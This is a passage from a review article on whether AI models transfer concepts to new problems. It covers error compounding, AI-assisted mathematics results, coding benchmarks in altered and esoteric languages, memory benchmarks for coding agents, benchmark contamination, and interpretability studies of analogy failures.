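None of these transformers is a large language model, and none was trained on physics texts. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them. The models had to predict the force at the other positions, and most of their predictions were poor.

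These models can all state Newton's law, but the prompt described the forces only as "outcomes", so a model had to connect the problem to gravity unprompted, like the students who received no hint from Gick and Holyoak. It could then calculate every force from one known force. Multiplying that force by its squared distance gives a constant, and dividing the constant by any other squared distance gives the force there. In the published prompt, the squared distance falls from about 729 to 657 between the first and last positions, so the force rises by about 11%. A poor answer could mean that a model didn't connect the problem to the law, or that it made a mistake while working out 440 values in writing. Telling the models that the outcomes were forces would help distinguish these two explanations.

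### How errors add up

Liu and colleagues also found that small early errors grow, a problem that affects any long calculation. They gave a model 50 of a planet's positions and had it generate the next 50, using each prediction as input for the one after. The predicted planet eventually fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Training the model on slightly wrong positions largely fixed this, because it learned to recover from errors.

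If the steps of a solution are independent, the chance that all of them are right is the product of their individual chances, as with the ten test grids of a generated ConceptARC puzzle. With twenty steps, that chance is 36% if each step is 95% likely to be right (0.95²⁰) and 82% if each is 99% likely.

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
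| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A check that finds and repairs four out of five errors cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, which raises the chance of getting all 20 steps right from 36% to 82%. Long software tasks can take hundreds of steps, so they depend on such checks. The check must also leave correct steps alone, because spoiling one in a hundred would lower the 82% to 67%.

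The calculation assumes that errors occur at random, which is often false. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 95% of problems but gets every step wrong on the other 5% because it lacks a rule they require. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, yet it solves 95% of the 20-step problems, not the calculated 36%. The leading models in *Humanity's First Exam* came closer to this pattern, since they repeated their mistakes on the same few questions.

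Checks can fail for the same reason. A model that left time dilation out of its solution may omit it again when reviewing the solution. If a check by the same model catches only one such error in five, a 20-step solution succeeds 44% of the time. A different kind of check, such as running code or trying an extreme case, is less likely to miss the same error.

Steps also differ in difficulty. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) separated finding a strategy for a proof from carrying it out. It tested four models from 2026 on 57 olympiad problems and gave some attempts a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 rarely failed when given the strategy, completing 162 of 171 proofs within a budget of 200,000 tokens and 168 within eight times that budget.

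Claude Opus 4.8 more often needed extra time to finish a proof after receiving the sketch. Its attempts without a sketch therefore didn't fit a formula that treats each new stretch of work as an independent chance of success. The formula's forecasts of how many of the 171 attempts would succeed were off by about seven, or by about three when Hasan and colleagues added their measurements of how long Opus took to carry out a strategy.

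The sketches included the strategy for the problem being solved, so they don't show whether a model can find that strategy in a different problem. They do suggest that transfer matters most in a long proof at the step of choosing the method. When that step is much harder than the rest, the average accuracy of the steps is a poor guide.

### Known techniques and new mathematics

In 2026, AI models solved research problems whose answers nobody knew. A model can't have memorised such an answer, but it may have read about a technique that leads to it. How much transfer a solution shows therefore depends on how different the problem is from those the technique had been used on before.

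The search for elliptic curves of high rank involved very little transfer. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its solutions in fractions can form infinite families, and the rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate them. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell used an unreleased Claude model to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days of each other. According to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, they know the field well and used a fairly simple prompt. Others have since reached 32.

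Epoch AI set the problem in *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, hoping that solving it would take a useful new idea. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that all the new curves instead came from the technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which cuts slices through a particular kind of surface. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves this way. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, sees no sign that any person or computer has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks. The models helped people apply a known technique, faster and on a larger scale, to the problem it was made for.

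The disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture is much stronger evidence. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs. In a large grid with a spacing of 1, a point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1. With better choices than 65, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, and the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

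In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found arrangements of points that disprove the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof and explains where its ideas came from. In that version, the exponent stays above 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute the conjecture.

Mathematicians can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Larger number systems also contain many numbers that lie exactly one unit from zero. The natural way to extend Erdős's method is to choose one of these systems and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that this gives only Erdős's result again, whichever system is chosen, so the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of systems.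 The model instead fixed the range of the points and let the number system grow without limit.

This required an endless sequence of number systems that stay manageable as they grow. Number theorists already had one, called an infinite class field tower. Researchers had used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Points from a high-dimensional lattice are an obvious choice in that setting, but much less so for a problem in the flat plane. Alon and colleagues traced other steps to earlier work, including an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and counted the move to ever larger systems as a new ingredient.

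The mathematicians disagree about how much credit the model deserves for the connection. Arul Shankar, who read its working, reports that the model went through ideas from many areas, spent most of its effort on counterexamples, and worked methodically once it had the crucial idea. He concludes that current models can have original and ingenious ideas. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He had thought of letting the number systems grow, but he found the approach intimidating and saw that it often fails. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who checked the proof could have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time if anyone had asked them to look.

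Wood's point does little to weaken the result as evidence of transfer, because the difficulty Wood describes is thinking of the right technique, the step where most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed. Nobody suggested class field towers to the model, and it was working against the accepted answer.

Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guesses that the disproof needs few hints, starting with "look for a counterexample". He estimates that a proof in the same field by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need many more because it used several surprising ideas. He would still have recommended the disproof for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and he expected models to soon produce results that are harder to dismiss. By September, Bischoff had reported that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes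 problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

The published successes don't show how often models succeed. Daniel Litt notes that the best results produced by AI alone have come from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solved some. Wood adds that a published disproof leaves out the times a model wrongly claimed a proof. She also criticises the model's paper for not citing closely related work, which makes it harder to tell which earlier ideas it drew on.

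## Coding tasks: new languages, new rules and earlier fixes

Transfer is convenient to measure in programming because researchers can run a program and compare its output with the right answer. They have tested it by changing a language's rules while keeping the algorithm the same, asking for a program that fits a few examples, and giving coding agents a bug related to ones the agents had already worked on. A coding agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, editing files and running commands.

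### Python that counts from one

In Python, the first item in a list has position 0. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that the first item has position 1.

```
prices = [5, 8, 2, 9]
total = prices[1] + prices[3]
print(total)
```

In Python, it adds the second and fourth prices and prints 17, but in ThonPy it adds the first and third and prints 7. ThonPy counts from one, as MATLAB and R do.

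The prompt included the new rule, and the programs came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. The models had to either predict what a program prints or write a program. The table gives GPT-4's percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Python | ThonPy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple checks of the rule | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| Predict the output of a program | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Write a program, all 164 exercises | 87.4 | 68.2 |
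| Write a program, 53 exercises where the numbering matters | 82.5 | 40.5 |

The simple checks tested whether the model had understood the rule, for example by asking for the item at position 4 of "qrstu". GPT-3.5 passed only 25.9% of them, so it mostly did not follow the rule, and its failures on whole programs show little more than that.

GPT-4 understood the rule, so its errors on whole programs may be small slips that add up. If it got 9% of list lookups wrong and each program had ten lookups, its Python score would fall from 73.5% to about 29%, close to the actual 24.8%. Ten lookups is a guess, but slips like these could explain most of the drop even if GPT-4 never lost track of the rule partway through a program.

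Worked examples narrowed the gap in a related experiment on adding two-digit numbers. In base 9, GPT-4 was right 38.6% of the time when the prompt only named the base, and 88.4% of the time with 16 worked examples. Wu and colleagues expect that people would adapt to such changes given enough time, but they didn't test any people.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, ran a stricter version with 11 newer models. They used a small language resembling C, and the prompt gave formal rules for every symbol. In one variant, the symbols swap meanings, so that + subtracts and < means "greater than", and the model has to follow rules that contradict what it learned in training. Another variant replaces the familiar symbols with characters from an ancient Caucasian script, so the model has no learned meanings to rely on.

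With the normal rules, the best models predicted a program's final state up to 90% of the time. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed and the programs became more complex. The added complexity matters because the hardest programs had a median length of 794 lines, and the models had to work out the result without running the code. The best model reached only 35% when it had to write out every step of a program's execution.

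### Languages with little training data

Some programming languages were designed as curiosities, and few people use them. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a strip of memory cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can read in several directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and Shakespeare programs look like the dialogue of a play. In May 2026, GitHub had about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

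*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short exercises, such as adding two numbers or counting primes. The top models solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the documentation in the prompt and up to five rounds of feedback from running the code. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average, which Sharma and Chopra took as a sign of a real limit on the models' ability.

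Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested some of the same models under better conditions in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. Each agent had its own folder, could run code as often as it liked, and worked through the 80 exercises in one session. It could submit three answers per exercise and was told only how many of six hidden tests each answer passed. The table shows the percentage of exercises that GPT-5.4 solved at its highest reasoning effort.

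| Language | Documentation only | Five rounds of feedback | Agent with its own workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

The limit therefore came from the test conditions, at least for GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5, which had also taken the earlier test, gained less from tools and averaged 11.3% as an agent.

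The strongest agents often avoided writing the strange language directly. On one Brainfuck exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that printed a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed. In Python, it could name memory cells and reuse a correct piece of Brainfuck wherever the same operation came up. Opus wrote the algorithm in a language it knew and had to work out Brainfuck's rules only for the building blocks, which it could reuse in later exercises.

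When the researchers forbade such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck exercises (36%) instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python. GPT-5.4's 36% was still far above the 6.2% it had scored with five rounds of feedback, so part of the improvement came from the freedom to test and revise, and most of the rest came from the generator.

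The team then tried to pass the strategy on to weaker models. Some received only written advice to build a generator from reusable parts and test it. Others received both the advice and a small library of helper code, drawn mainly from Opus's work, with no solutions to the exercises. The table gives the number of Brainfuck exercises solved out of 80.

| Model | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
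|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |

A one-sentence hint was enough for most of Gick and Holyoak's students, whose trouble was thinking of the earlier story. Here the advice barely helped Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini, so their trouble must have been carrying out the strategy. The library did much of that work for them by handling memory, arithmetic and the printing of numbers.

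Tests in a language made for real use better reflect everyday work. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 155 of the HumanEval exercises for Cangjie, a programming language Huawei released in June 2024. The models could answer from memory, search the documentation once or several times before answering, or search it freely and run code as they worked.

| Model | From memory | One search | Repeated search | Search and running code |
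|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2 | 40.0 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 65.8 | 81.9 |

Qwen3-Max lost 20 points without the tool for searching the manual and 20 points without the tools for running code, so documentation and test runs mattered about equally. Sharma and Chopra put good HumanEval scores in mainstream languages at 85% to 95%, so Claude nearly closed the gap within 15 turns per exercise. Knowing the algorithm was not enough. When DeepSeek and Qwen had a working Java program to translate but no documentation, neither produced a correct Cangjie version.

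### Working out a program from examples

In the languages above, the model knew what the program should do. In *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), it had to work this out from examples. The test used 1,114 Python functions from public sets of exercises. For each hidden function, the model got only ten inputs with their outputs, much as an ARC puzzle gives a few pairs of grids. It could try further inputs, up to 30 examples in all, and submit a program for checking up to two times. The checker searched for an input on which the program and the hidden function behaved differently, and reported any it found.

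Of 18 models, o3-mini did best, with 52.7%. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. A more lasting result is that o3-mini's first program reproduced all ten examples in 67.6% of cases but passed the checker in only 38.9%. More than two in five of the programs that fitted every example therefore failed the checker. Several functions often fit the same ten examples, just as two rules fitted the examples in the puzzle with the green shapes.

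The checker's standard is strict, however. In one case, the hidden function tested whether all the items in a list are different by turning the list into a set. The model's program compared the items in pairs, which gives the same answer for numbers and words. When the items are themselves lists, the hidden function stops with an error, because Python can't put a list in a set, but the model's program still returns an answer. The checker rejected the program because of this difference, even though the model had found the rule. Wei and colleagues don't count how many of the rejected programs were like this.

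Every model also scored higher when given a descriptive function name, such as "is_palindrome" instead of "solution". o3-mini's score rose to 59.5%. Such a name could help a model retrieve a function from its training data, since all the exercises were public, but it would also help a programmer who had never seen the exercises.

### Does one fix help with the next?

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether earlier fixes help coding agents with new bugs. *VibeMemBench* (2026) compares agents on the same tasks with and without a memory of earlier work, and *SWE Context Bench* (2026) lets agents look up records of past attempts.

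*MemDev-Bench*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), has the most careful design. They started from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent must fix real problems reported in public software projects. For each of 555 problems, they found earlier changes to the same project and had engineers judge whether each would help. An agent works through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system takes notes, then attempts the main task with those notes.

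The experiments ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Anthropic's Claude Code on 12 Python projects. The team chose 133 hard tasks, which the agent had failed in at least two of three runs without memory, and 50 easy ones, which it had solved in at least two. The table shows percentages averaged over five memory systems. "Gained" and "lost" are the successes that appeared and disappeared with memory, compared with new runs without it.

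| Tasks | Earlier tasks in memory | Solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | None | 35.3 | – | – |
| Hard | Related | 39.9 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Hard | Related and unrelated | 38.8 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Easy | None | 94.0 | – | – |
| Easy | Related | 94.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Easy | Related and unrelated | 93.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Memory helped a little on the hard tasks, with a net gain of about six tasks in 133. Any two sets of runs would show some gains and losses, so only the net change matters. On the easy tasks, it was less than half a task in either direction.

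The records of individual runs give better evidence that memory can hurt. Chen and colleagues read the runs in which the agent failed with memory on 76 tasks that it had solved three times out of three without it. They blamed the memory only if it had visibly shaped the wrong decision, and found 115 such cases. If every system attempted every task as planned, that is about 3% of the runs.

The most common fault was applying an old solution to the wrong component or the wrong stage of a process, often after the agent had opened the right file. In other cases, the old fix relied on assumptions that no longer held, the agent changed more than the task needed, or it kept to the remembered solution despite evidence against it. Faulty assumptions were most frequent when the memory held only related tasks, so an earlier fix can mislead the agent because it comes from a similar problem.

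The agents didn't become faster with a memory system, and took about 180 steps on a hard task with or without one. When the researchers instead put the complete records of the earlier tasks in the prompt, the agents took about a third fewer steps across the hard and easy tasks, though they had to process several times as much text. Chen and colleagues suggest that the full records preserve useful details, such as failed attempts and test results, that the memory system's notes leave out.

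That may not be the whole explanation. On the hard tasks, the agent averaged 185 steps without memory, 142 with the records of related tasks, and 115 when unrelated records were added. Unrelated tasks might teach an agent how to run a project's tests, but a very long prompt might also make it stop sooner. On the easy tasks, adding the unrelated records raised the share of successes lost from 0.7% to 4.2%.

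### Remembered fixes that look like transfer

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so the original fixes are online. When Chen and colleagues left web access unrestricted, their agent solved 93.3% of the 344 tasks without any memory, often by finding the published fix. When they blocked search engines and code-hosting sites, it solved 73.2%. The unrestricted score therefore overstated the agent's skill by about 20 points.

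A model without web access can still recall tasks from its training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests for this by hiding the project's code and showing the model only a task's identification number and a few fragments of the problem report, with more fragments added in each round. Human experts check whether the model's answers contain details of the task it hasn't yet been shown, which would mean it is recalling the task. The experiment follows OpenAI's analysis of why SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of the benchmark, no longer reliably measures what the leading models can do.

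Contamination can also distort a test of reuse. If a model has memorised the answers in training, it succeeds with or without memory, so the comparison shows no benefit from memory. An earlier fix in the prompt could instead trigger recall of a later one memorised in training, which would exaggerate the benefit. The history can also leak the answer, for instance when it contains a copy of the same fix made for another version of the software. Chen and colleagues therefore used only changes that came before the target task, and removed near-duplicates.

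Fresh or private tasks are the usual remedy. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new programming problems, and a private codebase stays useful for longer if the tester keeps the code away from model makers. Rare languages are a substitute, but they don't stay unfamiliar to models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct Cangjie from memory for 45% of the exercises, although the model came out only about a year after the language.

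Sharma and colleagues show that the same models can rank differently on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Their six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but between 11.3% and 99.7% on the strange languages. Contamination may have narrowed the range of SWE-bench Verified scores, but it is unlikely to be the only reason they are so close. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the strange languages but came within a point of Opus 4.6 on LiveCodeBench. It may be good at ordinary programming but bad at learning a new language on its own.

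### Catching a wrongly carried rule in a long task

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a document viewer whose users number pages from 1. The correct code is `pages[number - 1]`, because Python counts from 0. Weeks later, the agent reuses the fix in an export tool that already numbers pages from 0, so a request for the first page becomes `pages[-1]`. In Python, position −1 means the last item in a list, so the tool exports the last page without reporting an error.

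Existing tests do little to catch this. On 68 hard tasks that Chen and colleagues' agent failed in all three new runs without memory, about 97% of the tests that had passed before its changes still passed afterwards, but only 18% of the tests written for the fix itself passed. The person assigning the task therefore needs at least one test of the new behaviour, and should write it before the agent starts or have someone else write it. An agent that misunderstands the page numbers will probably write a test with the same mistake.

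The test must also use a case in which the old rule and the new one give different answers. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the standard Python solution still passed the tests for 111 of the 164 HumanEval exercises when list positions started at 1, so a model that ignored the change would have passed them too. In the export tool, a one-page document has the same weakness because its first page is also its last. A second variant with three pages exposes the mistake.

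An agent replacing working code can check the new version against the old one, as CodeARC does, by automatically searching for inputs on which the two behave differently. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, since some will not, as with the function that did not crash.

Stating the rule in the instructions is not always enough. GPT-4 was given the ThonPy rule and still got most programs wrong, although much newer models may do better. It is probably more useful to have the agent name the earlier fix it is relying on and the conditions that fix requires. In the example, the condition is "page numbers start at 1", and a reviewer who knows the export tool would see at once that it is false. The agent can also put the condition into the code as a check that stops the program when someone asks for page 0. None of these experiments tested this remedy, but it addresses the most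 common cause Chen and colleagues found for the 115 failures, which was reusing a solution without checking whether it still applied.

The best time for these checks is right after the agent first reuses a fix, because each new piece of code built on a wrong rule makes the mistake harder to remove.

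## Explanations of failed transfer and how they were tested

Some of the failures in the earlier tests have ordinary causes. The harness had dropped the rule from the model's view, the new problem was harder than the old one, or the model had settled on an unintended rule that also fitted the examples. The main explanations researchers have proposed within the models themselves are that a model does best on whatever was common in its training text, that it can represent a relation without applying it, that it handles versions of one task with partly separate internal mechanisms, and that neural networks have no built-in way of recombining parts. Other researchers doubt that the problem is unique to machines, because people also rely heavily on a problem's content.

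### Common and rare versions of a task

Language models are trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this should affect how the models perform other tasks. They predicted that models would be more accurate when the task is common in that text, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a smaller extent, when the input is. They expected likelihood to matter even in tasks with a single right answer, where it would not affect a solver who simply followed the rule.

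A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so "well" becomes "jryy" with a shift of 13 and "iqxx" with a shift of 12. Both shifts use the same method, but a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

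The same contrast appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The table gives GPT-4's percent accuracy on four of the comparisons. Pig Latin is a word game that moves the start of each word to its end and adds a syllable.

| Task | What differs | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
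|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of the rules | 42 | 23 |
| Decode a shift cipher | The answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97 | 53 |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | The input | 21 | 11 |

Only the Pig Latin comparison is relevant to concept transfer, because the model has seen the common version of the task many times and must now do a rare one. Unlikely answers cause a different problem, because a model that can apply the cipher may still write a familiar phrase instead of the correct one.

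In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Unlike the older models, it scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five tasks. The tasks might have become too easy to show a difference, so the team made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters more accurately than text shifted by 12 when the answer was an unlikely sentence. Making acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first hardly changed its accuracy (99.9% against 100%), but it wrote far more reasoning to do so.

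The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect on accuracy. On ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Training a model to reason had therefore removed most of the loss of accuracy caused by a rare rule on easy tasks, but much less of the effect of the answer's likelihood.

Models may still struggle with rare ciphers partly because they have trouble carrying out the rule. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that writes explicit instructions for a task, and these raised accuracy most on uncommon shifts. The researchers suggest that the instructions helped models wrap around from Z to A. But accuracy fell for GPT-4o, which often misplaced the letters s and t.

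These comparisons use tasks that happen to be rare, and such tasks might be harder for other reasons. Experimenters can rule this out by setting the frequency themselves. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) added examples of tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain to training data at chosen frequencies, then trained models of several sizes on it. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. This is direct evidence that frequency matters, and it gives one reason why the gaps in variant tests have narrowed as models have improved.

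Searching a model's real training text gives less clear results. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo 2, an open model whose training text anyone can search. When it wrote out its working, the model solved 82.0% of ordinary school maths problems but 25.6% of versions with longer numbers, decimals or binary numbers. Those versions are rarer, but they also need harder arithmetic, a problem that affected Apple's test too. In one task, the model did better on the unusual version. It was right 53.1% of the time when asked to capitalise the last word of a book title, against 26.7% for ordinary capitalisation.

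Li and colleagues also examined individual wrong words and numbers. In one case, the model miscounted the pitangas (a fruit) in a list and wrote "appearing 5 times", and "appearing 5" is a frequent sequence in its training text. They scored three ways in which training text could influence each wrong choice, and the influence of the immediately preceding words scored highest for up to 67% of the errors. One of the three scores is always the highest, so the 67% can't be read as the share of errors that memorised phrases caused.

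Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because models handle some unseen cases well. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. Zero could appear as the last digit of an answer, but never as a number in the sum or as the whole answer. The models then failed on sums that used zero as a number. Models trained with a different digit left out in the same way could handle that digit.

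A lack of examples alone does not explain the failure, because the other digits did not cause the same trouble. Zero is the only digit that changes nothing when added, so the models could not copy its behaviour from another digit. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples. Models that had first learned English, from text without arithmetic, needed about half as many. A model can therefore extend a rule to an unseen item that plays a familiar role, but needs examples when the role is new.

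*ShadowBench* (2026) reports that leading models still do better with names that were common in training, even when they write out their reasoning. The test measures recall, so it doesn't show whether these models still have trouble with rare versions of a rule.

### A relation that the model represents but does not apply

A model might instead work out the right relation but fail to apply it. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for this failure inside three models as they completed analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the relation is "author of" and the answer is George Orwell.

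The researchers first ruled out two other explanations for the results, missing knowledge and shortcuts. To check for missing knowledge, they asked each model to complete "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is", and discarded the analogy unless the model got both right. To check for shortcuts, they removed Jane Austen from the prompt, or left only "1984 is to". If the model still answered George Orwell, it didn't need the analogy, so they discarded that one too. From the remaining analogies, they took 500 that a model solved and 500 that it failed.

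Lee and colleagues then traced how information reached the answer by blocking attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use information stored at earlier positions in a text. They blocked it from the last position, where the answer forms, to one earlier word at a time. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers disrupted the answers, while blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, so the first two carried most of the useful information. In the failed analogies, blocking "as" in the earlier layers also often changed the answer, which suggested a problem where the first pair connects to the second.

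To find out what the model had stored at each word, the team copied its internal state at that word into a different prompt that led the model to describe it. Facts about the people and books were as easy to recover in failed analogies as in solved ones, but the relation "author of" was recovered much less often in the failed ones. Many analogies therefore failed because the model had not clearly formed the relation it needed to apply.

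The team used two repairs to separate these failures from the rest. First, they replaced the opening pair with one from an analogy the model had solved with the same relation, such as a different book and its author. This changed only the prompt and corrected about a third of the failures. For the analogies that still failed, they copied the internal state at the second word ("Jane Austen" in the example) into the position of "as". This made the relation available where the model needed to pass it on, and corrected between a quarter and two fifths of the remaining failures.

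| Share of failures fixed (%) | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 38.4 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
| By moving the internal state, among the rest | 38.1 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| By the two repairs together | 61.9 | 55.3 | 49.8 |

The second repair is the evidence that the model has a relation but does not use it. The reported gain is a best case, because Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the one that helped most. Copying in the state from an unrelated pair would have shown how many answers change simply because the state was disturbed. The models are also small, date from 2023 and 2024, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. A reasoning model can write "the relation is author and book" and then use that text when it answers, which might have the same effect as the repair.

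Lee and colleagues contrast this pattern with that of people, who usually have more trouble finding the relation than applying it.

In a second experiment, the models had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a first story. The wrong choice shared many nouns with the first story. The researchers paired words across the stories by how similar the model's internal states were for each word. When a model chose correctly, the first story matched the analogous one better, with "house" paired with "lungs" and "water" with "air". When it chose wrongly, the first story matched the one with the shared nouns better in most layers, so the model had followed what Gentner calls mere appearance.

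In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested the same explanation with a structure that no model could have seen in training. They placed unrelated words on a grid, walked through it at random and gave each of four open models only the resulting list of words. As the list grew longer, the models' internal states came to mirror the grid, with neighbouring words close together. Each model then saw examples of a rule, such as moving from each word to the one two steps below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word.

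The open models reached about 40% accuracy at best, although their internal states reflected the layout. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, accuracy rose, in some cases above 75%. The models could therefore learn the rule from examples, but had trouble applying it to a map they had to infer. Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the models had failed to connect the examples with the walk by adding solved cases to the start of the prompt, but this did not help.

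They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. These reasoning models did better than the open ones when the words lay along a line, but failed almost completely on grids. The Gemini models made virtually no mistakes when they were given the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though they could be marked correct without putting any word in the right place. It's unclear whether they failed to apply a good map or had only a rough one, because outsiders can't inspect their internal states.

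### Separate machinery for versions of one task

Even if a model has a general form of a relation, something else may be producing its answers. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) examined seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals, in four open models with up to 72 billion parameters. It presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

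The researchers searched the models' attention heads in two ways. The first search found the heads whose output pushed the model towards the right answer when copied into a scrambled prompt. The second found the heads whose output was most alike for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. The two searches picked almost entirely different heads. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads from one search and the top 20 from the other had between zero and four in common.

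The researchers tested what each group of heads contributes by adding its output to a new prompt. In one prompt, the model had to respond to "salty", and they tried to push it towards the opposite, "sweet". Output from the answer-driving heads worked when it was recorded from English open questions. Output recorded from French questions pushed the model towards French opposites, and output recorded from multiple-choice questions pushed it towards an opening bracket. Output from the format-independent heads pushed the model towards "sweet" in all three cases, although its effect was usually weaker than that of the answer-driving heads when the formats matched.

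These models represented "opposite" in a way that transferred between formats, but their answers depended mainly on attention heads tied to the format. This would explain why a model can represent a relation and still fail when the wording changes. It also fits the ConceptARC finding that Qwen3.5-27B's internal states group puzzles by operation more strongly than by concept.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared whole circuits rather than single heads. A circuit is a small part of a model's network that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task with the rest disabled. They scored circuits so that 1 means as good as the full model and 0 means no better than no circuit. They then tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also worked on another.

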